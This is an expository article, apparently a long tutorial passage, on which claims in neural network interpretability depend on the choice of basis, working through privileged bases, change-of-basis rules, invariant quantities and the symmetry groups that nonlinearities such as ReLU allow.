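# Basis-dependent and basis-invariant claims in neural network interpretability

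## What is a basis, and why does it matter when reading a neural network?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input list by a table of learned numbers, called the weight matrix, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Interpretability research tries to work out what the intermediate lists represent and how the network uses them. Some of its claims are basis-dependent, meaning they hold only in the coordinates the computer uses to store the numbers. For example, "Neuron 512 detects plurals" is a claim about the 512th entry of a list, and it could become false if the network held the same information along other axes. Other claims, such as those about the rank of a weight matrix, are basis-invariant. The rank is the number of independent directions the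 matrix's outputs can take, and it is the same whichever axes one picks.

Researchers have long studied both single units and patterns across many units. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of concepts spread over many units back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. It also describes how researchers in the mid-2010s went through language networks by hand and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Which approach suits a network depends on whether its coordinates are special or arbitrary. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that if the coordinates are arbitrary, studying individual units recovers nothing that studying randomly chosen directions would not. If the coordinates are special, unit-by-unit study is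 justified, and methods that ignore the axes discard real structure.

### Vectors, coordinates and bases

For each input, a layer produces a list of n numbers called an activation vector. We can treat this vector as a point in n-dimensional space, just as (3, 1) is a point on graph paper. There, (3, 1) means three steps along the horizontal arrow (1, 0) and one step along the vertical arrow (0, 1). Those two arrows form a basis, a set of vectors for which every vector in the space can be written as a weighted sum in exactly one way. The weights in the sum are the vector's coordinates.

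We could also use the arrows (1, 1) and (1, −1) as the basis. The point stays in the same place, but its coordinates become (2, 1), because 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1). A basis for an n-dimensional space has exactly n vectors. With fewer, some points can't be written as a combination of them, and with more, a point no longer has a single set of coordinates. A layer's native basis has one axis for each unit, and the computer stores the activations in this basis.

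A direction is where an arrow points, regardless of its length. The dot product of an activation vector with an arrow of length 1 measures how much of the arrow's direction the vector contains. It is computed by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Looking at a single unit is the special case in which the arrow lies along a native axis. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions, such as a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space.

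Researchers hope to find features along these directions. The word "feature" has no agreed definition. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, uses it for a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is Python code". The idea that features correspond to directions is a hypothesis, though a fair amount of evidence supports it.

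An orthogonal transformation is a change of basis that rotates or reflects the space, preserving all lengths and angles. An invertible transformation is any linear change of basis that can be undone, including stretches and shears, which can change lengths and angles. A quantity is invariant under a set of transformations if none of them changes it, so the term is informative only when the set is stated. For example, a vector's length is invariant under rotations, but most stretches change it.

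### The parts of a transformer

Most disputes about bases concern the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a set of components that pass information through one shared channel. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. The running sum is the shared channel, called the residual stream, and it has hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final sum into a score for each possible next token.

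An attention head moves information from one token's residual stream to another's. Its query and key matrices produce a query vector and a key vector for each token, and the dot products between queries and keys determine how strongly each token attends to the others. The value matrix extracts the information to move, and the output matrix converts the result back into residual-stream coordinates. Vectors inside a head are often only 64 or 128 numbers long.

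An MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) processes each token separately. It multiplies the residual-stream vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and projects back to the residual stream with a second matrix. The values between the nonlinearity and the second matrix are the MLP activations, and there are typically four times as many of them as residual-stream coordinates. Each is a neuron in the strict sense, meaning one coordinate of a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. The residual stream doesn't apply such a function, so it is safer to call its entries "coordinates" or "units".

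Normalisation rescales the residual-stream vector before a block uses it. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight and adds a learned constant. A simpler version, RMSNorm, leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates.

### Two features and a 45-degree turn

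A layer might have only two units, one whose value rises with plural nouns and one whose value rises with French text. An English sentence about dogs gives (1, 0), and a French sentence about one dog gives (0, 1). Anyone who records the first unit over a thousand sentences will correctly report that it detects plurals.

If we rotate all the vectors anticlockwise by 45 degrees, the plural feature sits at (0.71, 0.71) and the French feature at (−0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 is 1/√2, rounded. The second unit now goes up for both features, while the first goes up for plurals and down for French. A French sentence about several dogs, which used to give (1, 1), now gives (0, 1.41), so the first unit is zero even though both features are present. Because each unit now mixes the two features, the layer is harder to interpret one unit at a time.

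The rotation preserves all the information. If an input contains the plural feature at strength 3 and the French feature at strength 1, its old vector was (3, 1) and its new one is (1.41, 2.83). The dot product of the new vector with (0.71, 0.71) is still 3, and its dot product with (−0.71, 0.71) is still 1, up to rounding. The two features are also still at right angles. But each feature no longer matches a single unit, so reading the network unit by unit no longer works.

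A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Lawrence Chan's *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024) lists one way a layer can look polysemantic even though it has room for every feature it represents, which is that the features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes. In that case, some rotation would align each feature with its own axis, but finding that rotation is difficult.

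### Three things that "changing the basis" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for three different operations, and readers can easily mistake an experiment that performs one for evidence about another. We can see how they differ by keeping the input with vector (3, 1) and adding a next layer that computes twice the plural strength minus the French strength. This layer has weights (2, −1) and outputs 5.

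The mildest operation is redescription. An analyst records the vector (3, 1) and rewrites it in another basis as (1.41, 2.83). The network's output is still 5, because only the analyst's record has changed. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, viewed recorded residual-stream values in a randomly chosen basis to check whether the native coordinates had unusual statistics. de Varda and colleagues likewise rotate recorded activations before comparing them with other models or with brain scans. Comparing recorded values across bases can show that the native axes are unusual, but not, by itself, that the network's computation depends on them.

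A function-preserving rewriting goes further and changes the weights, so that the internal coordinates change but every output stays the same. In the example, the earlier layer now actually produces (1.41, 2.83), and the next layer's weights become (2.12, 0.71). The output is 2.12 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83, which is still 5. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the general form for a two-layer network without nonlinearities. If the network computes W₂W₁x for an input x, inserting any rotation O and its inverse gives (W₂O⁻¹)(OW₁)x, which is the same function. A unit in the middle could therefore represent almost anything without affecting the outputs.

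The same trick works on a whole transformer if its normalisation allows it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained one with a form of RMSNorm that uses a single learned scale for all coordinates. They then drew a random rotation and multiplied it, or its inverse, into every matrix that takes input from the residual stream or adds output to it. The test loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, barely changed; retraining from a different random start changes it far more. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, notes that the embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix must share the same rotation for the computation to stay exact. The permitted rewritings differ from one part of a network to another.

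The third operation rotates the activations and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so the network computes a different function. The next layer still has weights (2, −1), but it now receives (1.41, 2.83) and returns 2 × 1.41 − 2.83, which is zero up to rounding.

Adjusting the next layer's weights would easily repair the damage here, because everything in the example is linear. That repair no longer works if a nonlinearity is applied after the rotation. ReLU, a common nonlinearity, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. It has no effect on the French feature in its original position, (0, 1). After the 45-degree rotation, however, it changes (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), and rotating that back gives (0.5, 0.5), so an input that was purely French now looks half French and half plural.

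Brown and colleagues tested how much of this damage training can repair. They took a small image classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to a layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained all the layers after it on the original data. They then repeated this layer by layer. Accuracy fell substantially despite the retraining. The drop grew as the rotations reached deeper layers, and was about as large as when the frozen layers had random weights. This is good evidence that the later layers could not work equally well from any basis, but it does not show whether a person would find the individual neurons meaningful.

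### When a basis is privileged

The main idea behind the term "privileged basis" is the difference between a layer that tolerates rotation and one that does not. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains it informally using word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. If we multiply all the embeddings by a random invertible matrix M and apply M⁻¹ to the weights that follow, the coordinates change but the model computes the same outputs. We therefore have no reason to expect the original coordinates to be meaningful, and the embedding has no privileged basis. Researchers have to find interesting directions some other way, for instance by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", which gives a difference that can be added to "king" to land near "queen".

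Many other layers apply an activation function such as ReLU to each coordinate. This breaks the symmetry and makes the native axes special, so training is somewhat more likely to align features with them. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, only the tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations in a transformer have a privileged basis. The residual stream, queries, keys and values do not, so on this view it makes little sense to ask what one of their coordinates means.

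That list considers only the architecture, but training can single out axes too. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, scales its updates separately for each stored weight, so it treats a rotated copy of a network differently from the original. Nanda therefore regards privilege as a matter of degree. Under a broader definition, a basis is privileged if the architecture or the training process treats it differently from its rotations.

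Nanda's glossary distinguishes a privileged basis from an interpretable one. One can predict a privileged basis from the network's structure before looking at any data, whereas an interpretable basis is one whose directions turn out to match understandable features, wherever they point. However, de Varda and colleagues call an axis privileged if it recurs across independently trained systems or lines up with an interpretable feature. Both properties have to be established by experiment, and an activation function doesn't guarantee either of them.

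Elhage, Hume and colleagues attach the same caveat to their own definition. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons, but often they do not. The effect can be weak. Chan notes that when each feature is rare, two of them seldom occur together, so keeping them on separate neurons helps the network little during training.

Another explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than the space has dimensions, using directions that are not all at right angles. In one of the toy networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, five features that were each absent 90% of the time were arranged in two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so when only one feature is active, at strength 1, the dot product with a neighbour's direction is about 0.31. The network has to tolerate that interference or filter it out. This case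 is harder than the 45-degree example because no rotation can give each of five features its own axis in two dimensions. Superposition therefore makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they can also occur without it.

The usual tool for this situation is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained model that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the activation vector by an encoding matrix, keeps only the K largest results and sets the rest to zero. It then adds up the K corresponding dictionary directions, each weighted by its result, plus a fixed offset. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. An SAE dictionary usually has far more directions than the space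 has dimensions, so it is not a basis, and its directions can point anywhere relative to the native axes.

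## Which quantities stay the same when the basis changes?

When the plural and French features turned by 45 degrees, the activation vector and the next layer's weights turned with them, and the output stayed at 5. The vector and the weights follow the same rule only under rotations and reflections. If we stretch an axis instead, the vector's coordinates and the weights change in opposite ways. Weight matrices and covariance matrices follow other rules. We need the rule for each kind of object to work out which quantities stay the same.

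### Vectors and readouts

Let P be an invertible matrix whose columns are the new basis vectors, written in the old coordinates. If x is the old list of coordinates for an activation vector and x′ is the new list, then

x = Px′, and therefore x′ = P⁻¹x.

The lecture slides *Math 4377/6308 Advanced Linear Algebra* use this convention, and every formula below follows it. Many interpretability papers instead multiply the old activations by a matrix M to get the new ones, in which case M is P⁻¹.

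Most examples here use P = diag(10, 1), the matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It makes the first basis vector ten times longer, so the first coordinate becomes ten times smaller, just as a length of 30 millimetres is 3 centimetres. The coordinates (3, 1) become (0.3, 1).

A linear readout turns an activation vector into a single number by taking a weighted sum of its coordinates, rᵀx, where the superscript T (transpose) turns a column into a row. One row of the next layer's weight matrix is a readout. Substituting x = Px′ gives rᵀPx′, which equals (Pᵀr)ᵀx′, so the new weights have to be

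r′ = Pᵀr.

A change of basis multiplies vectors by P⁻¹ and readouts by Pᵀ, the inverse transpose of P⁻¹. The textbook chapter *Dual spaces and tensors* proves the same rule for any linear measurement on a vector space. In our example, the readout (2, −1) becomes (20, −1), and 20 × 0.3 − 1 is still 5. If we had wrongly transformed the readout as a vector, it would have become (0.2, −1), and the result would have been −0.94.

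For an orthogonal transformation, Pᵀ and P⁻¹ are the same matrix, so the two rules coincide. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example in which a network with three hidden units is rewritten in a rotated basis. The same rotation matrix R multiplies both the vector that the input writes into the hidden layer and the readout that produces the output. In the new coordinates, one of the three axes has no effect on the output, so even whether a unit is disconnected can depend on the choice of axes.

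A gradient is also a readout, because it lists how much the output would change per unit of change in each activation. It therefore changes with the basis the way weights do, even though it has as many entries as the activation vector. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) estimates the effect of an edit, such as a new background texture in a photograph, by multiplying the change in activations by the gradient. If a rescaling multiplies one unit's activations by 10, it divides that unit's gradient by 10, so the product doesn't change. Shu also warns against feeding gradients directly into estimators built for activations. Adding a gradient to an activation vector causes the same problem, because the sum depends on the basis unless the change of basis is orthogonal.

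Each coordinate is itself a readout, because we get the k-th new coordinate of x by applying the k-th row of P⁻¹ to x. These rows make up what *Dual spaces and tensors* calls the dual basis. When the basis vectors are not at right angles, the dual vectors point in different directions from the basis vectors. For example, in the basis (1, 0) and (1, 1), the vector (3, 1) has coordinates 2 and 1, because it equals 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). Its dot product with the first basis vector is 3 rather than 2, because the second basis vector also has a component along the first. Its dot product with the first dual vector, (1, −1), is 2, the correct coordinate. So the direction along which a layer writes a feature can differ from the direction that reads it back without interference from other features, even when there are no more features than dimensions.

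### Maps from a space to itself

Some matrices take in a vector from a space and return another vector in the same space. In a transformer, an attention head's value and output matrices multiply together into such a map, from the residual stream back to the residual stream. If y = Ax, and we write both x and y in the new basis, then Py′ = APx′, so

A′ = P⁻¹AP.

Mathematicians call A and A′ similar matrices. They describe the same map in two coordinate systems.

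An eigenvector of A is a non-zero vector v that the map only rescales, so that Av = λv, and the factor λ is the eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are the solutions of det(A − λI) = 0, where I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant, the factor by which a matrix scales volumes (with a minus sign if it also reflects). Because the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants,

det(P⁻¹AP − λI) = det(P⁻¹(A − λI)P) = det(P⁻¹) det(A − λI) det(P) = det(A − λI).

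The equation for λ is therefore the same in both bases, and so are its solutions and the number of times each one repeats. Setting λ to 0 shows that the determinant is also the same. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, doesn't change either. For any two square matrices of the same size, tr(XY) = tr(YX), so tr(P⁻¹AP) = tr(APP⁻¹) = tr(A). Dotsenko, in *Linear Algebra I*, concludes that the trace and determinant must reflect geometric properties of the map rather than of the coordinates.

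The matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2) sends (1, 0) to itself and (1, 1) to (2, 2), so its eigenvalues are 1 and 2. With P = diag(10, 1), A′ has rows (1, 0.1) and (0, 2). The change of basis shrinks one entry by a factor of ten but leaves the eigenvalues at 1 and 2, the trace at 3 and the determinant at 2.

### Singular values

Singular values behave differently because they measure lengths. The matrix A maps the vectors of length 1 to an ellipse (an ellipsoid in higher dimensions), and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA.

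Suppose we apply one orthogonal change P to the inputs and a possibly different orthogonal change Q to the outputs, so that A′ = Q⁻¹AP = QᵀAP. Then

A′ᵀA′ = PᵀAᵀQQᵀAP = Pᵀ(AᵀA)P = P⁻¹(AᵀA)P.

A weight matrix W keeps its singular values under orthogonal changes of basis. If orthogonal matrices P and Q change the input and output bases, W becomes W′ = QWP⁻¹. Since Qᵀ = Q⁻¹ and Pᵀ = P⁻¹, W′ᵀW′ = P(WᵀW)P⁻¹. This matrix is similar to WᵀW, so it has the same eigenvalues, and their square roots are the singular values. The argument fails if P or Q stretches the space, because its transpose is then not its inverse.

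For our matrix, AᵀA has rows (1, 1) and (1, 5), with eigenvalues 3 + √5 and 3 − √5. The singular values of A are the square roots of these eigenvalues, about 2.29 and 0.87. The change from A to A′ only measures one coordinate in larger units, but A′ᵀA′ has rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 4.01), and the singular values become about 2.00 and 1.00.

Stretching the other axis moves the singular values the other way. With P = diag(1, 10), the matrix becomes (1, 10) and (0, 2), and its singular values are about 10.25 and 0.20. A more extreme stretch can make the larger value arbitrarily large, but no change of basis can bring it below 2. The largest singular value is the most that the map can lengthen any vector, and the map doubles the length of the eigenvector (1, 1) in any basis. The product of the two singular values also stays at 2, because it equals the absolute value of the determinant.

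The singular values 2.00 and 1.00 are so close to the eigenvalues because the eigenvectors are nearly perpendicular in the new coordinates. There they are (1, 0) and (0.1, 1), about 84 degrees apart, while in the old coordinates they were (1, 0) and (1, 1), 45 degrees apart. If we used the eigenvectors as the basis, the matrix would be diagonal, with entries 1 and 2, and the singular values would equal the eigenvalues exactly. A large gap between the singular values and the eigenvalues therefore means that the eigenvectors are far from perpendicular in the current coordinates.

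The two summaries also describe different properties of a map. Eigenvalues describe what happens when we apply the map repeatedly. For example, the eigenvalues of A² are 1 and 4, the squares of A's eigenvalues. The singular values of A² are about 5.04 and 0.79, whereas squaring A's singular values gives about 5.24 and 0.76. As the textbook chapter *Structure of operators in inner product spaces* explains, the singular value decomposition uses one orthonormal basis (perpendicular vectors of length 1) for the inputs and another for the outputs. It therefore shows a lot about how a map changes lengths but little about its eigenvalues.

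### Maps between two spaces

Most weight matrices in a network lead from one space to another. The first matrix of an MLP block, for instance, takes residual-stream vectors to the inputs of the neurons. The input and output spaces then have separate bases. If x = Px′ on the input side and y = Qy′ on the output side, the matrix W becomes

W′ = Q⁻¹WP.

The equation Wv = λv means that the output is a multiple of the input. We can check that only if we know which output coordinate corresponds to which input coordinate. If W isn't square, the equation doesn't make sense. A square matrix between two different spaces is more dangerous, because software will still return eigenvalues for it. If we swap the order of A's two outputs without changing the inputs, the rows become (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the eigenvalues change from 2 and 1 to 2 and −1. The singular values remain 2.29 and 0.87, since a swap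 is an orthogonal change.

If we allow any invertible P and Q, only the shape and rank of W are sure to stay the same. The rank doesn't change because P only relabels the inputs, and Q⁻¹ maps the set of possible outputs one to one onto a set with the same number of dimensions. We can turn any matrix of rank r into one with r ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. For example, if W is invertible, choosing Q = WP makes W′ the identity matrix. So two matrices of the same shape and rank are the same map in different coordinates, if we can choose those coordinates freely.

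Rounding errors and noise from training tend to leave a matrix with no singular values exactly equal to zero, so researchers often estimate its rank by counting the singular values above some threshold. This count can change with the basis. For example, the matrix diag(1, 0.001) has one singular value above 0.01, but if we measure its second output in units a thousand times smaller, it becomes the identity matrix, which has two singular values above 0.01.

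### Covariance matrices and bilinear forms

A bilinear form takes two vectors and returns a number, and is linear in each of them. The dot product is the standard example, as Raghavan (2025), in *Notes and Exercises on Bilinear Forms*, points out. In a transformer, the attention score between two tokens is another. If the head computes the query as W_Q x and the key as W_K y, then their dot product is xᵀBy, where B = W_QᵀW_K. Substituting x = Px′ and y = Py′ gives x′ᵀPᵀBPy′, so

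B′ = PᵀBP.

This rule, called congruence, uses Pᵀ where similarity uses P⁻¹. The two rules agree when the change of basis is orthogonal but differ when it is a stretch. So although a head's query-key matrix B and its value-output matrix are square matrices of the same size, only the value-output matrix keeps its eigenvalues under every change of basis for the residual stream.

A covariance matrix C records how a layer's coordinates vary together over many inputs. Its diagonal holds each coordinate's variance, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs. Because x′ = P⁻¹x, the matrix becomes

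C′ = P⁻¹C(P⁻¹)ᵀ.

The covariance matrix C also changes by congruence, but with (P⁻¹)ᵀ in place of P. The inverse appears because C acts on readouts rather than on vectors. The variance of a readout r over the dataset is rᵀCr, which stays the same when r and C each change by their own rule.

The rules give different results when applied to the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which has eigenvalues 3 and 1, with P = diag(10, 1) as before. If the matrix represents a map, its rows become (2, 0.1) and (10, 2), so it is no longer symmetric, but its eigenvalues are still 3 and 1. If it represents a bilinear form, its rows become (200, 10) and (10, 2), and its eigenvalues are about 200.5 and 1.5. If it is a covariance matrix, its rows become (0.02, 0.1) and (0.1, 2), and its eigenvalues are about 2.005 and 0.015. Which rule applies depends on what the matrix represents, which can't be determined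 from its entries alone.

The covariance case matters in practice because principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance, which are the eigenvectors of C. The eigenvalues are the variances along those directions. For the same data, the top component accounts for 3 out of 4 units of variance, or 75%, in the old coordinates and over 99% of the variance in the new ones.

A change of basis P preserves the eigenvalues of every covariance matrix C exactly when P is orthogonal. If P is orthogonal, then (P⁻¹)ᵀ = P, so C′ = P⁻¹C(P⁻¹)ᵀ = P⁻¹CP, which is similar to C and therefore has the same eigenvalues. Conversely, if P preserves the eigenvalues of every covariance matrix, it preserves those of C = I. Then C′ = P⁻¹(P⁻¹)ᵀ is a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues all equal 1, so it is the identity and P is orthogonal.

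Sylvester's law of inertia states that congruence preserves the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, even when the change of basis stretches the space. If the matrix is diagonal, a change of scale multiplies each diagonal entry by the square of a non-zero number, so each entry keeps its sign. The textbook chapter *Bilinear and quadratic forms* proves the general case by describing the number of positive eigenvalues without coordinates, as the dimension of the largest subspace in which xᵀBx is positive for every non-zero x. An invertible change carries that subspace to another of the same dimension on which the new form is positive, so the count stays the same.

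*Bilinear and quadratic forms* also works through the expression 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂², which comes from our matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). A rotation turns it into a sum of two squares with coefficients 3 and 1, while completing the square gives 2(x₁ + x₂/2)² + 1.5x₂². The coefficients depend on the method, but both are always positive. The expression x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², and no change of coordinates will make both coefficients positive.

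Variances are never negative, so Sylvester's law preserves only the rank of a covariance matrix C, which is the number of independent directions with nonzero variance. If C has full rank, a change of basis can turn it into the identity. This is called whitening, and it makes every direction look equally important because they all have the same variance.

### Eigenvectors and singular vectors

An eigenvector stays the same arrow when the basis changes, but its coordinates change like those of any other vector. From Av = λv we get A′(P⁻¹v) = P⁻¹Av = λ(P⁻¹v), so the corresponding eigenvector of A′ is P⁻¹v. In our example, (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), which A′ doubles to (0.2, 2). A claim such as "the top eigenvector is concentrated on unit 2" is therefore basis-dependent, even though the eigenvalue is not. The angle between two eigenvectors also depends on the basis, and in our example it went from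 45 to 84 degrees.

The singular vectors of A are the input directions that A sends to the axes of the ellipse, together with those axes. They remain the same vectors, written in new coordinates, only when the change of basis is orthogonal. A stretch changes them because it changes how length is measured. For example, A lengthens inputs most in the direction (1, 4.24), but the corresponding direction for A′, translated back into the old coordinates, is (1, 3.01).

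Even with the basis fixed, singular vectors aren't fully determined. Their signs are arbitrary, since flipping an input direction and its output direction together leaves the matrix unchanged. When a singular value repeats, the directions are ambiguous too. The matrix diag(3, 3, 1) lengthens every vector in the plane of the first two axes by a factor of 3, so the matrix determines that plane, but any two perpendicular unit vectors in it can serve as the top two singular vectors. A program will still print two specific vectors, but their directions within the plane reflect the software's choice rather than a property of the matrix.

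Nearly equal singular values are almost as bad as exactly equal ones. Adding 0.005 to both off-diagonal entries of diag(3, 2.99) turns the singular vectors by 22.5 degrees but moves the singular values by only about 0.002. When singular values are this close, it is safer to report the subspace their singular vectors span than the individual vectors.

### A table of quantities

The table compares four sets of transformations. A permutation reorders the coordinates. A permutation with scaling also multiplies each coordinate by its own non-zero number. The orthogonal transformations include all permutations but not unequal scalings, and the invertible transformations include the other three sets. "Same" means every transformation in the set preserves the quantity, and "changes" means some of them alter it.

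Principal angles compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other, and each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen in each subspace. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Kurtosis across coordinates measures how much a few extreme coordinates dominate a vector. It is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance.

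| Quantity | Permutations | Permutations with scaling | Orthogonal | All invertible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of a matrix | same | same | same | same |
| Eigenvalues of a map from a space to itself | same | same | same | same |
| Numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues of a symmetric bilinear form | same | same | same | same |
| Eigenvalues of a covariance matrix | same | changes | same | changes |
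| Singular values | same | changes | same | changes |
| Euclidean length | same | changes | same | changes |
| Principal angles | same | changes | same | changes |
| A single coordinate | same value, new position | rescaled, new position | changes | changes |
| Count of non-zero coordinates | same | same | changes | changes |
| L1 norm | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Kurtosis across coordinates | same | changes | changes | changes |

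The eigenvalue row for maps applies only when the input and output share a basis. If they have separate bases, even permuting one of them can change the eigenvalues, as in the example with swapped outputs.

Researchers use the quantities in the last three rows to judge whether a representation is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero or close to it. A rotation can change all three. For instance, some rotation takes (4, 0, 0, 0) to (2, −2, 2, −2), since both have length 4. The count of non-zero coordinates rises from 1 to 4, the L1 norm doubles from 4 to 8, and the kurtosis falls from 2.33 to 1. This sensitivity is useful because a measure with the same value in every rotated basis could never show that the native axes were unusual.

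### Taking the definition of length along

Euclidean length fails in the last column partly because we keep using the old formula after changing the basis. In our first example, (3, 1) has length √10, or about 3.16, but the usual formula gives about 1.04 for its new coordinates (0.3, 1). The dot product is a bilinear form whose matrix is the identity in the original basis, and by the congruence rule that matrix becomes G = PᵀP in the new one, here diag(100, 1). Using G, the squared length is 100 × 0.09 + 1 = 10, as before. *Bilinear and quadratic forms* derives the same correction for any basis whose vectors are not at right angles. We can correct angles and singular values in the same way.

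The "changes" entries for length in the table therefore apply only if one keeps using the plain dot product in the new coordinates. An analyst who uses G instead gets the same lengths as before, but those lengths are still defined by the old coordinates. Whether that definition deserves special treatment depends on whether the network uses it, which linear algebra can't determine.

Length can also be defined from the data. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes an "interaction basis" that is the same whichever invertible transformation one applies to the activations first. The method starts by whitening the activations, which removes any stretch, so two analysts who started from different coordinates now differ by at most a rotation or reflection. It then uses the eigenvectors of a second matrix as the axes. These rotate or reflect with the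 coordinates, so both analysts get the same axes, up to sign. As with singular vectors, if the second matrix has repeated eigenvalues, the method determines only the subspace that belongs to them, and the axes inside it remain arbitrary.

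## Which changes of basis does a network's architecture allow?

We can find out whether a network depends on the ordinary definition of length, or on the axes in which the computer stores its activations, by working out which function-preserving rewritings each part of the network allows. If such a rewriting changes a quantity, that quantity is not a property of the function the network computes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) therefore requires a claim about a model's function to remain true under every rewriting that the architecture allows at the place where the researcher recorded the activations. The place matters because the same rewriting can change a head's queries and leave the residual stream unchanged.

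The easiest case is two matrices with nothing between them. Inserting any invertible matrix M and its inverse between them leaves the outputs unchanged, so the activations in the middle can be written in any basis. M multiplies the old activations to give the new ones, so it is the P⁻¹ of the previous section. In the other cases, something sits between the two matrices, and we have to check which M can be applied before it and undone after it.

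### Layers with a coordinate-wise nonlinearity

Suppose a layer computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ applies the same function to each coordinate. If we replace W₁ with AW₁, the nonlinearity receives Az instead of z = W₁x. We can repair this in the next layer only if there is a fixed matrix B with

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

Replacing W₂ with W₂B⁻¹ then gives the original output. If the layer adds a bias b before the nonlinearity, b becomes Ab. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of invertible matrices A that have an invertible partner B the intertwiner group of σ. This set is a group because it contains the products and inverses of its members. Setting z to each column of the identity matrix in turn shows that B = σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹, where σ acts on each entry. Godfrey and colleagues worked out the group for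 six choices of σ.

| Function applied to each coordinate | Permitted A | Partner B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the identity) | all invertible matrices | A |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | permutations | A |
| ReLU | permutations with positive scaling | A |
| Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a fixed slope other than 1 | permutations with positive scaling | A |
| Gaussian bump, proportional to exp(−z²/2) | permutations with sign flips | A with every entry made positive |
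| Power, zᵈ with d at least 2 | permutations with non-zero scaling | A with every entry raised to the power d |

We can derive the ReLU entry by trying a few inputs. Let aⱼ be column j of A, and let eⱼ be the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. For z = −eⱼ, ReLU(z) is zero, so ReLU(−aⱼ) must also be zero, and A has no negative entries. For z = eⱼ, we get Beⱼ = aⱼ, so B = A. Now take z = eⱼ − teₖ, with t positive and k different from j. ReLU turns this into eⱼ, so ReLU(aⱼ − taₖ) must equal aⱼ however large t is. If aⱼ and aₖ both had a positive entry in the same row, a large enough t would make that entry of ReLU(aⱼ − taₖ) zero, so it would no longer match aⱼ. Each row of A therefore has only one non-zero entry, and since A is invertible, so does each column. The only changes allowed are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. For example, a neuron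 with activation 3 and outgoing weight 2 can become one with activation 30 and outgoing weight 0.2.

The sigmoid allows fewer changes of basis because doubling its input doesn't multiply its output by a constant. The definition also excludes flipping the sign of a sigmoid neuron's input, since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) and the matrix B can't add the constant 1. We could still make this change if we adjusted the next layer's bias to account for the constant.

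*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists two more functions. Layers with tanh allow sign flips as well as permutations, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A radial function, which multiplies the whole vector by a number that depends only on the vector's length, allows every orthogonal transformation. So a nonlinearity doesn't have to single out the native axes. ReLU and the sigmoid do so because they act on each coordinate separately.

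Finding some weight changes that preserve a network's function doesn't prove that there are no others. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) calls a symmetry group maximal if it connects any two weight settings that compute the same function, apart from a negligible set of weights. Its smallest example is the function abx with weights a and b. Multiplying a by a non-zero c and dividing b by c connects any two settings with the same product ab, unless that product is zero. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the zero function, but no c turns one into the other. For tanh networks, the paper cites Fefferman and Markel's 1993 theorem that the function determines the weights up to permutations and sign flips.

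### Recovering the neuron axes from the ReLU group

Each neuron has a positive axis, which is a half-line starting at the origin. An invertible matrix maps the set of these half-lines to itself exactly when it belongs to the ReLU group (Godfrey and colleagues, Theorem 3.3).

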